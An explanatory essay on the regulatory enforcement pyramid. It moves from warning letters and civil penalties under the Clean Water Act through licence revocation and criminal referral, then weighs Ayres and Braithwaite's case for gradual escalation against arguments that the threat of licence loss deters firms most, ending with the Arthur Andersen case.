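# Licence revocation, civil penalties and criminal referral as an enforcement pyramid

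## The sanctions regulators use and the order they come in

An enforcement pyramid ranks sanctions from mild to severe, and a regulator moves up it when a firm does not comply with the law. Letters and negotiated orders, which are common, form the base. Fines come above them, and loss of a licence and criminal prosecution, which are rare, are at the top. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who developed the idea with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, says a regulator should normally try the cheaper, less coercive strategies at the lower levels first.

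In the United States, for example, breaching a single condition of a water pollution permit can lead to almost every sanction on the list. Suppose a small electroplating shop coats steel parts with zinc and releases its treated rinse water into a river. Its permit under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, limits how much zinc the water may contain. A pump in the treatment system fails, and the discharge exceeds the limit for ten days. The shop has to monitor its own water, so it measures the excess and reports it to the regulator, which is either the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency running an approved permit programme.

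### From a warning letter to a fine

EPA's database compares such reports with the permit and records any excess automatically. Kelley, Werner and Caballero (2024) point out in *New Definitions for Key Terms and Action Categories*, an EPA memo, that not every excess becomes a "finding of violation". A finding is a documented determination, based on the evidence available, by someone with the authority to make it. A **warning letter** requires only a potential finding. In it, enforcement staff set out the facts and the rule, ask the shop to correct the problem within a stated time (the memo gives 45 days as an example) and describe what the agency may do next. EPA classes the letter as informal because the shop can ignore it without committing a new violation. Its only immediate effect is an entry in the shop's compliance history, which counts later if the agency or a court sets a fine.

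The agency goes further with a **notice of violation**, in which it warns the shop that an enforcement action is coming and invites it to settle. Agency staff again decide on evidence they already hold, without a judge. The shop has still lost nothing except perhaps legal fees.

The next step is an order. Once EPA finds a violation, the enforcement section of the U.S. Code's water pollution chapter directs the agency either to order the shop to comply or to sue it. If a state issued the permit, EPA can first notify the state and give it thirty days to act. In practice the agency tries to negotiate, and most enforcement actions end in a settlement, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on civil enforcement. A settlement with the agency is a **consent order**. If the government has already gone to court, the parties sign a **consent decree** and file it there. Under both, the shop accepts binding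 duties, such as replacing the pump, installing a backup and sampling the water more often. It does not have to admit that it broke the law, but it gives up some control over how it runs the plant. Unlike ignoring a letter, breaking a compliance order is a separate violation with its own penalties.

A **civil penalty** is a fine without a criminal conviction. It can reach the shop by two routes. On the administrative route EPA imposes the fine itself, after giving the shop notice and the chance of a hearing, and the shop can then appeal to a court. The statute sets two classes of administrative penalty. The smaller stops at $25,000 in total and the larger at $125,000, before adjustment for inflation. On the civil judicial route the Justice Department sues on EPA's behalf and a judge sets the amount. The statutory maximum there is $25,000 per day for each violation, but inflation adjustments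 have raised it to $68,445, by the account in PolicyRisk's *EPA Gives Environmental Fines Their Annual Inflation Boost*. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies, because a government shutdown left the statisticians without the price data for a 2026 update, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. (OMB is the White House budget office.)

Ten days over the limit therefore expose the shop to a court penalty of up to $684,450. A judge would probably set the penalty well below that for a broken pump, since the statute requires the court to weigh the seriousness of the violation, the money the firm saved by it, the firm's past record, its efforts to comply and the effect of the fine on the firm. Civil liability under the environmental statutes is strict, so a firm is liable even for an honest accident. According to EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement*,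 the government need only show a greater than 50 percent chance that the allegation is true.

### Withdrawing the licence

**Suspension** withdraws a licence temporarily, while **revocation** withdraws it permanently. A licence here means any official permission that an activity legally requires, whatever it is called. The definition for federal agencies in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) is similarly broad, covering permits, certificates, registrations and charters.

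The water rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, let the permitting authority modify the shop's permit, revoke and reissue it on new terms, or terminate it. Unusually, they do not list suspension as an option. Other laws do, such as the ocean-dumping statute, whose penalties section (*33 USC 1415*) has a subsection on revoking and suspending permits. For the plating shop, the nearest equivalent to suspension is a temporary injunction, a court order to stop discharging for a time, which the government can seek in the same civil suit as the fine.

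The permitting authority can terminate a permit, which is revocation in the sense used here, for noncompliance with any of its conditions or for failure to disclose a relevant fact in the application. The ten days of zinc violations would be enough. The authority must follow a formal procedure. For federal licences generally, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, also requires written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires immediate action. An agency can reach a similar result more quietly by refusing to renew a permit when it expires.

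So little proof is needed because of how licensing works. Most business activity is lawful until some rule forbids it, so a government that wants to stop it must show that the firm broke a rule and then persuade a court to intervene. Licensing reverses this by making an activity unlawful unless it is permitted. The U.S. Code makes the discharge of any pollutant by any person unlawful unless it complies with the Act, and a permit then allows a particular discharge, on conditions, "notwithstanding" that general ban. Once the permit is gone, the ban applies again without anyone having to convict the shop. If the shop keeps discharging, each day is a new violation, however clean the water is.

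Under the permit rules, a permit conveys no property right, so the owner cannot treat it as an asset like the building. The owner also cannot argue in defence that the shop could have met the limit only by halting or cutting production. A plating shop that loses its permit to release rinse water has to find another outlet for the water or stop plating altogether, which also harms workers and customers who had no say over the pump.

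### Criminal referral

In a **criminal referral**, the agency hands a case to prosecutors. The Justice Department then decides whether to charge the shop, its manager or no one. EPA can supply evidence and argue for a prosecution but cannot bring one itself.

The prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most environmental crimes they must also show some degree of intent. The usual charge is a "knowing" violation, where the defendant was aware of the facts that made up the violation. If the pump failed overnight and nobody noticed, the case is civil. If the manager knew that the pump was dead and kept the line running to finish an order, it may be a crime. The Clean Water Act also reaches carelessness, and it has a separate offence for falsifying reports or tampering with monitoring equipment. The maximum penalties for a first conviction rise steeply with fault:

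| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | $25,000 per day | 1 year |
| False statement or tampering with monitoring | $10,000 | 2 years |
| Knowing violation | $50,000 per day | 3 years |
| Knowingly putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $250,000 ($1 million for an organisation) | 15 years |

The daily fine for a crime committed knowingly is lower than the inflation-adjusted civil maximum, so a conviction does not necessarily cost a company more than a civil suit would have. Criminal prosecution is the more severe sanction because of the conviction itself and the possible consequences for individuals.

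Criminal referral is usually drawn at the top of the pyramid, but it does not have to come last. The pyramid ranks sanctions by severity, and an agency can use several at once or skip some. The Clean Water Act does not require EPA to send a warning letter before it sues. If EPA has already collected an administrative penalty for the ten days of zinc violations, the government cannot sue for a second civil penalty over the same violations. But EPA could still order repairs, and the permitting authority could move to terminate the permit, while prosecutors investigated whether the manager had lied in the monthly report. Treating the pyramid as a fixed sequence is most misleading in serious cases, where administrative, civil and criminal actions are most likely to run at the same time.

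### The firm and the people in it

Most of these steps apply to the firm. The firm pays for the new pump and the fine and loses its permit, and its owners and sometimes its staff bear the cost. The person who decided to leave the pump broken may have moved to another job by then.

Some sanctions apply to individuals rather than companies. Prison is one, since a company cannot serve a sentence. The Clean Water Act allows civil penalties against both individuals and companies, but its criminal provisions expressly include "any responsible corporate officer", broadly an executive with authority over the operation in question. Some regulatory schemes also allow a work ban, which bars a named person from a regulated job or from the whole industry. A ban resembles licence revocation, but it restricts a person's career rather than a company's business.

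Two further sanctions are **exclusion**, which bars a company or person from receiving payment from government health programmes, and **debarment**, which bars them from government contracts. Neither makes the underlying business illegal, but exclusion might be about as damaging as losing a licence for a drug maker that gets much of its revenue from public insurance.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

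A sanction can reduce future harm in two quite different ways. Deterrence works through the threat: a firm complies because it expects violating to cost more than it gains. The basic model multiplies the chance of being sanctioned by the cost of the sanction. If *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, *S* the cost of the punishment and *B* the benefit of violating, then a firm that cares only about money and takes risks at face value will comply when

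*p* × *S* > *B*.

If the plating shop would save $100,000 by leaving the pump alone and the regulator punishes half of all such violations, the fine has to exceed $200,000 for compliance to be cheaper. If the regulator punishes one in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 million, which a small shop may not have. The regulator can also keep the fine at $200,000 and increase the chance of punishment from one in ten to one in two, which raises the expected fine from $20,000 to $100,000. More inspectors and bigger fines are substitutes in that both raise the expected fine.

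The right size for a penalty depends on its aim. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, a review of the research, separate absolute deterrence from optimal deterrence. Absolute deterrence aims to stop every violation, so the expected penalty must at least match the offender's gain. Optimal deterrence aims to stop only the violations that do more harm than good, so the expected penalty must match the harm. Real penalties often meet neither standard. They give the example of the US Coast Guard's fines for oil spills, which a statute capped at $5,000 per spill. A 1987 analysis they cite found the fines too low to deter large spills and too high for small ones.

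The same review distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect on the firm that was punished, from **general deterrence**, the effect on everyone else. General deterrence also requires that other firms hear about the punishment and think it could happen to them. A fine that the plating shop pays quietly may deter the shop without deterring the plater across the river.

**Incapacitation** prevents further harm by removing the offender's ability to act, so it does not depend on how the offender weighs the penalties. A shop without a permit cannot lawfully discharge zinc, but a shop that pays a fine can go on polluting the next day. Revocation and prison both incapacitate the offender and deter others, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which effect reduced violations. The distinction matters most where one more violation could be catastrophic. Deterrence can fail there if the firm misjudges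 the risk, while incapacitation fails only if the firm defies the ban or evades it, for instance by moving the work elsewhere.

The formula can cover every step on the ladder, from a warning letter, which may be quite likely but costs the firm almost nothing, to revocation, which hardly ever happens but could cost it everything. It does not show which of these threats managers think about when they decide how to act. When Oregon's environmental regulator surveyed 450 companies in 2004, 38 percent said they had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about inspections of other facilities, and only 14 percent after hearing about penalties on other firms. Yet the companies also rated forced shutdowns, criminal prosecution and damage to their reputation as more important than financial penalties. These are firms' own accounts of their motives, so they deserve some suspicion. They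 also do not settle whether firms change their behaviour because of the gradual climb from one sanction to the next, the prospect of losing the licence, the prospect of prison, or repeated inspections with larger fines each time.

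## The case for climbing step by step

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that an enforcement pyramid works mainly because the regulator escalates gradually. When they wrote, most regulators relied on persuasion, while most scholars of regulation thought companies obeyed only under threat of tough penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed both, and should try persuasion first, punish a firm that takes advantage, and return to persuasion once the firm complies. They called this responsive regulation because the regulator's next move depends on what the firm has just done.

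Braithwaite had come to a similar view earlier by studying coal mine disasters. In *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), he examined 39 of them and blamed corporate crime rather than human error or forces of nature. He still wanted inspectors to begin with persuasion, partly because it takes fewer resources. An inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also encourages companies to look for loopholes. The state closes them with ever more specific rules, and inspectors end up checking small, visible violations and missing larger hazards.

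Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw many cases in which a mine's safety director took an inspector aside, described a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and pointed out the files that proved it. Inspectors who acted like police heard much less. What friendly inspectors learned could later support a prosecution, and people had more reason to talk to an agency that sometimes prosecuted.

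Persuasion alone fails against firms that care only about money. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, the main purpose of punishing the 5 percent is to keep the 75 percent obeying.

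### Why licence loss comes above prosecution

Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, plant shutdown or temporary licence suspension, and finally permanent licence revocation. They thought this sequence might suit workplace safety, environmental protection or nursing homes, but not banking. Other versions end with prosecution. Scott draws one in *The regulatory state and beyond* for Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, where prosecution comes after compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments.

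Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the shape of the pyramid than about which sanctions fill each layer, but there is a reason for their order. Fines and prosecutions work mainly through deterrence, so they fail against a firm that does not respond to threats, or one that gains more from its offence than any available penalty would take away. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented taking orders so much that they let the state close them down. Revocation still stops such firms by incapacitating them.

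Ranking licence revocation above criminal punishment suits a company better than a person, because a company can often keep trading after a conviction but not after losing its licence. A manager facing prison would probably rank the two sanctions the other way round.

### The game between the regulator and the firm

Ayres and Braithwaite based part of their argument on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, had modelled enforcement as a repeated game between an agency that wants less pollution and a firm that wants lower costs. In each round, taken here as a year, the firm either complies in good faith or evades, and the agency is either flexible or enforces every rule to the letter. The table shows the yearly pollution removed and the firm's total cost, including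 sanctions.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Scholz based two of the four outcomes loosely on pollution cases in California, and the other two are hypothetical. In one case, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent, and cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have, at much lower cost. In the other, the firm and the agency fought for years before the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

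If the game lasts one round, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side has a reason to cooperate. Evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. So the firm evades, the agency enforces every rule, and they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million.

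In a repeated game the agency can play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, enforces strictly in the year after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again in the year after the firm complies. Let *w* be the weight the firm gives to a dollar of next year's costs compared with a dollar now. It is lower if the firm's capital is expensive, or if the firm doubts that it will meet the agency again. In millions of dollars, the firm's long-run costs are then:

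- 2 / (1 − *w*) if it complies every year
- 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*) if it evades every year, since it gets away with this only once

When *w* is above 0.5, complying every year costs a firm less than evading every year. It also costs less than alternating between the two, in which case the firm pays $1 million in the years it evades and $4 million in the years it complies. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company. At that value, complying forever has a present cost of $10 million, and evading forever $13 million.

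The strategy fails unless the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. In a one-off encounter, *w* is zero and evasion is the better choice for the firm, as it may be for a firm close to bankruptcy. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this and gave the example of a customs offender in a foreign country who will never meet the same officials again.

Tit-for-tat restrains the agency too. If a firm pays for a cleaner process and the agency then demands the scrubber as well, the firm's costs rise to $4 million and it has little reason to cooperate again. Scholz warned that agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe are likely to crack down in this way on all firms, whatever their record.

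### The benign big gun

A severe sanction in reserve makes persuasion more effective. Suppose new sanctions add $8 million to both of the firm's costs in the right-hand column, because the firm is punished for last year's evasion whether or not it has since complied. The threshold for *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and even a firm that gives little thought to next year does better by complying. The extra $8 million could be a fine or a one-in-ten chance of a shutdown that costs $80 million. If firms believe the threat, the agency seldom has to carry it out and can spend most of its time on advice and negotiation.

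Ayres and Braithwaite called an agency of this kind a **benign big gun**. The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, yet commentators described the Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too close to the industry, so the pattern is weak evidence that big guns work. Research on inspections and rising fines, discussed later, measures the gains from escalation more directly.

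A severe sanction may be useless on its own. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator can justify it only for extraordinary offences, so stations have little to fear if they commit lesser ones. Scott calls this a "broken pyramid", with nothing between a warning and revocation. Intermediate sanctions fix this by giving the agency a plausible next step. They also discourage delay. Under simple tit-for-tat, a firm may benefit from holding out to negotiate a more lenient deal, but it no longer does if each refusal brings a larger penalty and more frequent inspections.

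The threat of harsher action can even persuade a firm to help punish itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission got the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on each company's misconduct and which senior managers it should dismiss or demote. This saved the Commission much of the cost of investigating.

Some agencies rely on bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of British water-pollution inspectors, who knew that the courts imposed derisory fines and so talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court. Such a bluff works only until a determined firm calls it, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

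### Sorting firms by their record

In the United States, the EPA rarely pursues the violators it finds, and when it does, the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms comply a good part of the time. Heyes and Rickman call this puzzle the Harrington paradox in *Regulatory Dealing*. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a solution in 1988, a model in which the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group and moves them between the two according to their record.

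Suppose that compliance costs a firm 10 per period and that the firm has a discount factor of 0.9, so a cost of 10 next period counts as 9 today. Violators in the lenient group pay no fine but have a 0.2 chance of being caught and moved to the strict group. There the regulator inspects with probability 0.5, fining violators 15 and keeping them in the group, and returning compliant firms to the lenient group. The expected fine in the strict group is 7.5, less than the cost of complying, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would violate in both groups.

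A firm that looks further ahead can do better. Let *L* be its expected long-run cost if it starts in the lenient group and *T* its cost if it starts in the strict group. If it complies only in the strict group, then

*L* = 0.9 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*T*)

*T* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5*L* + 0.5*T*)

and solving the two equations gives *L* = 24.7 and *T* = 38.4. No other fixed plan is as cheap from either starting point:

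| Firm's plan | Cost starting in lenient group | Cost starting in strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always violate | 48.2 | 75.0 |
| Comply only in strict group | 24.7 | 38.4 |
| Comply only in lenient group | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Always comply | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the strict group, complying costs the firm 2.5 more than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group, where its future costs are 13.7 lower. That chance is worth 6.2 after discounting, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, complying would cost 10 and only remove a 20% chance of moving to the strict group, which would raise the firm's future costs by 13.7, so the firm violates.

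Over time this firm spends two-sevenths of its periods in the strict group, so it complies about 29 percent of the time, and it never pays a fine. If the regulator kept every firm permanently under the strict group's inspections and fines, none would comply. Because firms in the strict group can earn better treatment, even a fine of 8 would be enough to make this firm comply there. This again requires the firm to care about the future. With a discount factor below about 0.43, it would violate in both groups even at the original fine of 15.

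The firms in Harrington's model have no conscience and nobody tries to persuade them, so the model supports escalation without relying on Braithwaite's view of human nature. But the gain can be limited, since the firm still violates the rules 71 percent of the time.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. They attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people do not work out the best plan exactly. Heyes and Rickman's model offers a rival explanation for the paradox, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. Frequent compliance with few penalties therefore does not by itself prove Harrington right.

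Rewards for good behaviour also complicate the case for imposing the maximum sanction. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) models regulators that reward a strong record and firms that can stay out of a regulated activity altogether. In that setting, the maximum sanction may not be the best one.

### Firms and agencies that do not fit

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue that many firms respond more to competitors or industry culture than to the regulator. If a regulator knows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. They would prefer the regulator to study the firms first and choose the opening sanction to suit them.

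Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that regulators could identify hopeless cases in advance, because the same company, and even the same manager, can be responsible one month and ruthless the next. By Baldwin and Black's account, Braithwaite later revised his position. He still wanted regulators to open with negotiation, but then to keep negotiating with virtuous firms, deter rational ones and revoke the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. This is more realistic, but it requires regulators to judge motives, which the original theory had tried to avoid. Baldwin and Black see the change as a fundamental break with the game-theory roots of tit-for-tat.

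Their other main objection is about agencies. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement at the British environment department, where fisheries inspectors had to cover a huge area of sea and many landing sites. The inspectors could check only a very small share of boats and catches, and nobody knew how many violations they missed. Three bodies were responsible for identifying cattle, so a farmer might not know which to listen to. Elsewhere an agency may lack the middle sanctions, fear the political consequences of using the harsh ones, or know that the courts will impose trivial fines.

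Legislators can fix some of this by adding the missing sanctions. An agency can also get others to put pressure on violators. Scott describes British inspectors of public bodies, including the prisons inspectorate, who had no formal sanctions and used the press to shame bodies that broke the rules. Braithwaite extended the idea to poor countries, whose governments struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and called it "networked escalation". But neither approach helps with undetected violations. Scholz's game assumes that by the end of each round both sides know what the other did, and in the fisheries case the agency often did not. Such a regulator has to improve detection before adding more sanctions to the pyramid.

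Climbing step by step can also be unfair. Baldwin and Black report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's criticism that a firm can cause widespread harm and be punished lightly because it cooperates, while a stubborn firm is punished heavily for something minor. Scott answers that regulators should publish their enforcement policies. That makes the treatment predictable, but it does not make it proportionate to the harm. Baldwin and Black would allow a regulator to start near the top of the pyramid when the potential harm is too large to give a firm a second chance.

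### Firms that already want to comply

Punishment can also discourage people who were willing to obey. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer, Smith, who misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. An auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him, so Smith stops trying to understand the law and concentrates on beating the auditor. If the auditor had assumed an honest mistake, Smith would probably have apologised and repaid the money. Ayres and Braithwaite cite psychological research, including a review of more than 50 studies in which rewards, surveillance and deadlines tended to weaken people's own motivation afterwards. Much of the related work involved children and students, so it may not apply to companies.

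They wanted regulators to keep punishment in the background, where dishonest firms would notice it and honest ones would seldom think about it. They therefore criticised OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, for constantly imposing petty fines, which annoyed employers without frightening them.

In practice, it is hard to keep punishment in the background. Etienne cites several studies in which regulators alienated firms even when they tried to be responsive. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesises that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where people think the rule is right, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with the law about who is to blame. If they think the rule is wrong, they may well see a tougher response as bullying. Gezelius keeps the pyramid but wants governments to build the capacity to bring law and local morality closer together,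 which also requires more skill from inspectors.

### What the pyramid leaves out

The drawing became far better known than the rest of the theory. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners liked it because it justified their professional discretion, and that scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without challenging the politics of the time. As a result, in Mascini's view, researchers neglected the questions about regulating capitalist economies that Ayres and Braithwaite had put at the centre of their book.

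One of the ideas lost was **tripartism**, which gives a union or public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In the game, cooperation depends on the same people meeting repeatedly, but so do bribery and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, which breaks up the relationships that tit-for-tat depends on. A third party with power of its own could expose a corrupt deal without ending the relationship. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, Braithwaite credits union leadership and inspections by workers with a more than hundredfold fall in coal-mine deaths over the 20th century. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, given how much else about mining changed in those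 years.

Braithwaite responded to Mascini and other critics in *Relational republican regulation* (2013). He accepted that later writing on the theory, including his own, had underemphasised its republican concern with protecting people from domination, but he did not give up escalation.

*When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) redraws the pyramid as a "regulatory diamond", which combines compliance regulation, for firms that fall short of the law, with aspirational regulation, for firms that could exceed it. The pyramid addresses only the first group. Braithwaite had already added a separate "pyramid of supports", which encourages industry leaders to improve further and then pull laggards up towards their standards. Such rewards give a firm something to lose well before its licence is at risk.

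## The case that losing the licence deters most

Some writers on corporate crime doubt that warnings and fines do much, and think firms obey mainly because the government could close them. Ramirez, in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, calls for a "corporate death penalty", the usual name for a sanction that puts a firm out of business. *FCPA Sanctions*, an article on foreign bribery, treats fines as a cost of doing business and debarment as the better deterrent. Revocation is the most direct threat of this kind for a firm that cannot operate without a licence.

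A fine takes a fixed sum, whereas revocation stops all current and future revenue from the licensed activity. Revocation does not have to wait for a criminal trial, and it incapacitates firms that the threat fails to deter. Braithwaite and Geis, in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, argued that incapacitation can work against corporate crime even though it had disappointed against ordinary crime. As with the benign big gun, the threat of revocation also helps against firms that keep their licences. According to Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, an agency's largest credible threat determines how much it can get from every firm it bargains with.

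### The deterrence trap

Suppose a violation would earn a firm $200 million, and the regulator detects and punishes 5 percent of such violations. The fine has to reach $4 billion before the expected penalty matches the gain. A firm worth $1 billion cannot pay that, and raising the fine above $1 billion adds no deterrence, because the firm would be bankrupt either way. Coffee (1981) called this the **deterrence trap** in *No Soul to Damn*. His example was a $10 million company that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8 percent risk of being caught, which would require a fine of $12.5 million.

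If *W* is the most a firm can lose, no penalty on the firm will deter it unless

*p* × *W* > *B*.

For the $1 billion firm, the chance of punishment has to be above 20 percent.

Coffee thought the chance was often much lower. Price-fixing tends to come out because it involves many firms and employees, and the conspirators must recruit or drive out any new competitor. A safety or environmental violation may involve only one firm, and people harmed by an unsafe product may never learn what harmed them. Managers can also persuade themselves that a safety decision was a matter of judgement, which makes criminal intent hard to prove.

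Revocation falls into the same trap, since a firm cannot lose more than its own value. Even if the firm's entire $1 billion value depends on the licence, a 5 percent chance of losing the licence is an expected loss of $50 million, a quarter of the gain. The owners may lose less if they can sell the equipment or move into unlicensed work.

But revocation can take more from a firm than a cash fine can. A firm has to pay a fine from cash, asset sales or borrowing, and Coffee expected banks to be reluctant to lend to a newly convicted company. Much of a firm's market value consists of expected future profits, which the firm cannot hand over but can lose if its licence is revoked. If the $1 billion firm could raise only $300 million, fines would fail to deter it whenever the chance of punishment was below 67 percent, while revocation would fail only if that chance was below 20 percent.

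Coffee proposed another way to reach this value, the **equity fine**, which a company pays by issuing new shares to a state fund for crime victims. If the $1 billion firm had to double its number of shares and give the new ones to the fund, its existing owners would lose about $500 million while its factories kept running. An equity fine could therefore match much of revocation's financial threat, though it would not incapacitate the firm.

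### Speed and proof

A better argument for licence loss is that a regulator can impose it more often than a criminal penalty. Suppose an agency detects 30 percent of violations. If prosecutors can convict the firm in a quarter of those cases, the chance of punishment is 7.5 percent. If the agency can revoke the licence in four-fifths of them, the chance is 24 percent. The $1 billion firm then faces an expected loss of $240 million, more than the $200 million gain. With an equally large penalty that required a conviction, the expected loss would be only $75 million.

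Federal agencies can withdraw a licence or debar a firm without a conviction, as Alexander and Arlen point out in *Does Conviction Matter?*. These sanctions require less proof than prosecution, which is a clear advantage, but no less than civil fines.

Suspension can come even sooner, because the federal government can suspend a contractor while an investigation is pending, as Levine, Eyre and Zhou (2016) explain in *The Impact of Criminal Conviction on Public Sector Contractors and Grantees*. Revocation can be much slower. The drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson kept its registration for years after a judge recommended revoking it.

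Easier proof also doesn't make violations more likely to be detected. If the agency detects only 5 percent of them, the expected loss is $50 million even if it revokes the licence for every violation it detects.

Severe penalties can also force innocent firms to settle. In Coffee's example, a company with a 10 percent chance of losing a $30 million claim does better to settle for $2.5 million, even if it did nothing wrong. He cites the makers of corrugated containers, whom prosecutors indicted for price-fixing in 1978. Most of them settled the private lawsuits that followed, for an estimated $310 million in total, but two of the largest pleaded not guilty and won acquittals. A firm that could lose its licence has even more reason to settle, and a low standard of proof makes its position worse.

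### What managers stand to lose

Coffee argued that most corporate crime starts with lower and middle managers, who are under pressure to meet profit targets. Suppose a violation carries a 40 percent risk of detection, which is more than the company would accept. If obeying the law gives the manager a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing a target, he may well break it, since a fine on the company hardly affects him.

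Licence loss affects him more, because he loses his job if the business closes. But in this example it would not be enough to deter him. Even if detection always led to revocation, he would have a 40 percent chance of losing his job if he violated the rules, compared with 50 percent if he complied.

Senior executives are probably easier to deter this way. They often own shares in the company, and Coffee cites evidence that they fear losing their positions in a hostile takeover. They also set the profit targets and decide how much to spend on compliance. The threat is weaker for an executive who expects to leave before anyone discovers the violation.

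### A firm can close only once

*Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) argues that the threat of closure can even reduce compliance. In its example, a law firm worth 160 has two equal partners, each of whom loses 80 if it closes. An offence by either partner has a 90 percent chance of closing the firm. A partner who expects the other to obey the law faces an expected loss of 72 from an offence that would earn her 30, so she obeys too. If she expects the other to offend, however, the firm already has a 90 percent chance of closing. Her own offence raises that chance to 99 percent, which adds only 7.2 to her expected loss, so she offends too.

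A fine of 80 per offence works better here because each offence then costs each partner an expected 36, whatever the other partner does. An offence that brings in 30 is therefore never worth committing.

The same problem can discourage a firm from monitoring its staff. In another of their examples, a company with assets of 100 has two employees, each of whom will commit fraud unless the company prevents it, and the government detects every fraud. Moderate monitoring prevents each fraud 20 percent of the time, and extensive monitoring 50 percent of the time. The company's expected penalties are then:

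| Penalty | Moderate monitoring | Extensive monitoring | Saving from extensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure after any fraud | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 per fraud | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Closure only if both commit fraud | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the company will pay for it under the second and third rules but not under the first, the harshest. Hamdani and Klement say their argument applies to administrative sanctions as well as criminal ones. A licensing agency with discretion over revocation can largely avoid the problem by revoking licences only when a firm's violations are widespread.

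They accept that the threat of closure can work well when conviction is fairly unlikely, because each offender then has less reason to expect that someone else's offence will close the firm anyway. But if conviction is very unlikely, the deterrence trap applies. Closure therefore has its greatest advantage over fines at an intermediate probability of conviction.

### Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company about to collapse in an accounting scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began an inquiry into Enron that October, and within days Andersen staff were shredding documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice.

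Andersen's sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, which a firm of that size could easily have survived. But under SEC rules, a firm with a felony conviction cannot audit public companies without a waiver, and the SEC had not promised one, as Brickey (2003) reports in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. State regulators could also have revoked the firm's licences. Andersen closed its public auditing practice at the end of August, by which time its US workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

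Those who think losing the licence deters most see the conviction as important because it ended Andersen's right to audit public companies. They can also point to how little earlier penalties had achieved. In 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million fine over false audit reports for Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and accepted a permanent injunction against further securities violations. The SEC also suspended an Andersen partner for improper professional conduct, but by the time it announced the sanctions, Andersen had promoted him to a job that included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits.

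In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction. According to the Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far*, the judge's instructions had let the jury convict with virtually no proof of culpability. The government can refund a fine when a conviction is reversed, but it could not bring back the clients and staff Andersen had lost.

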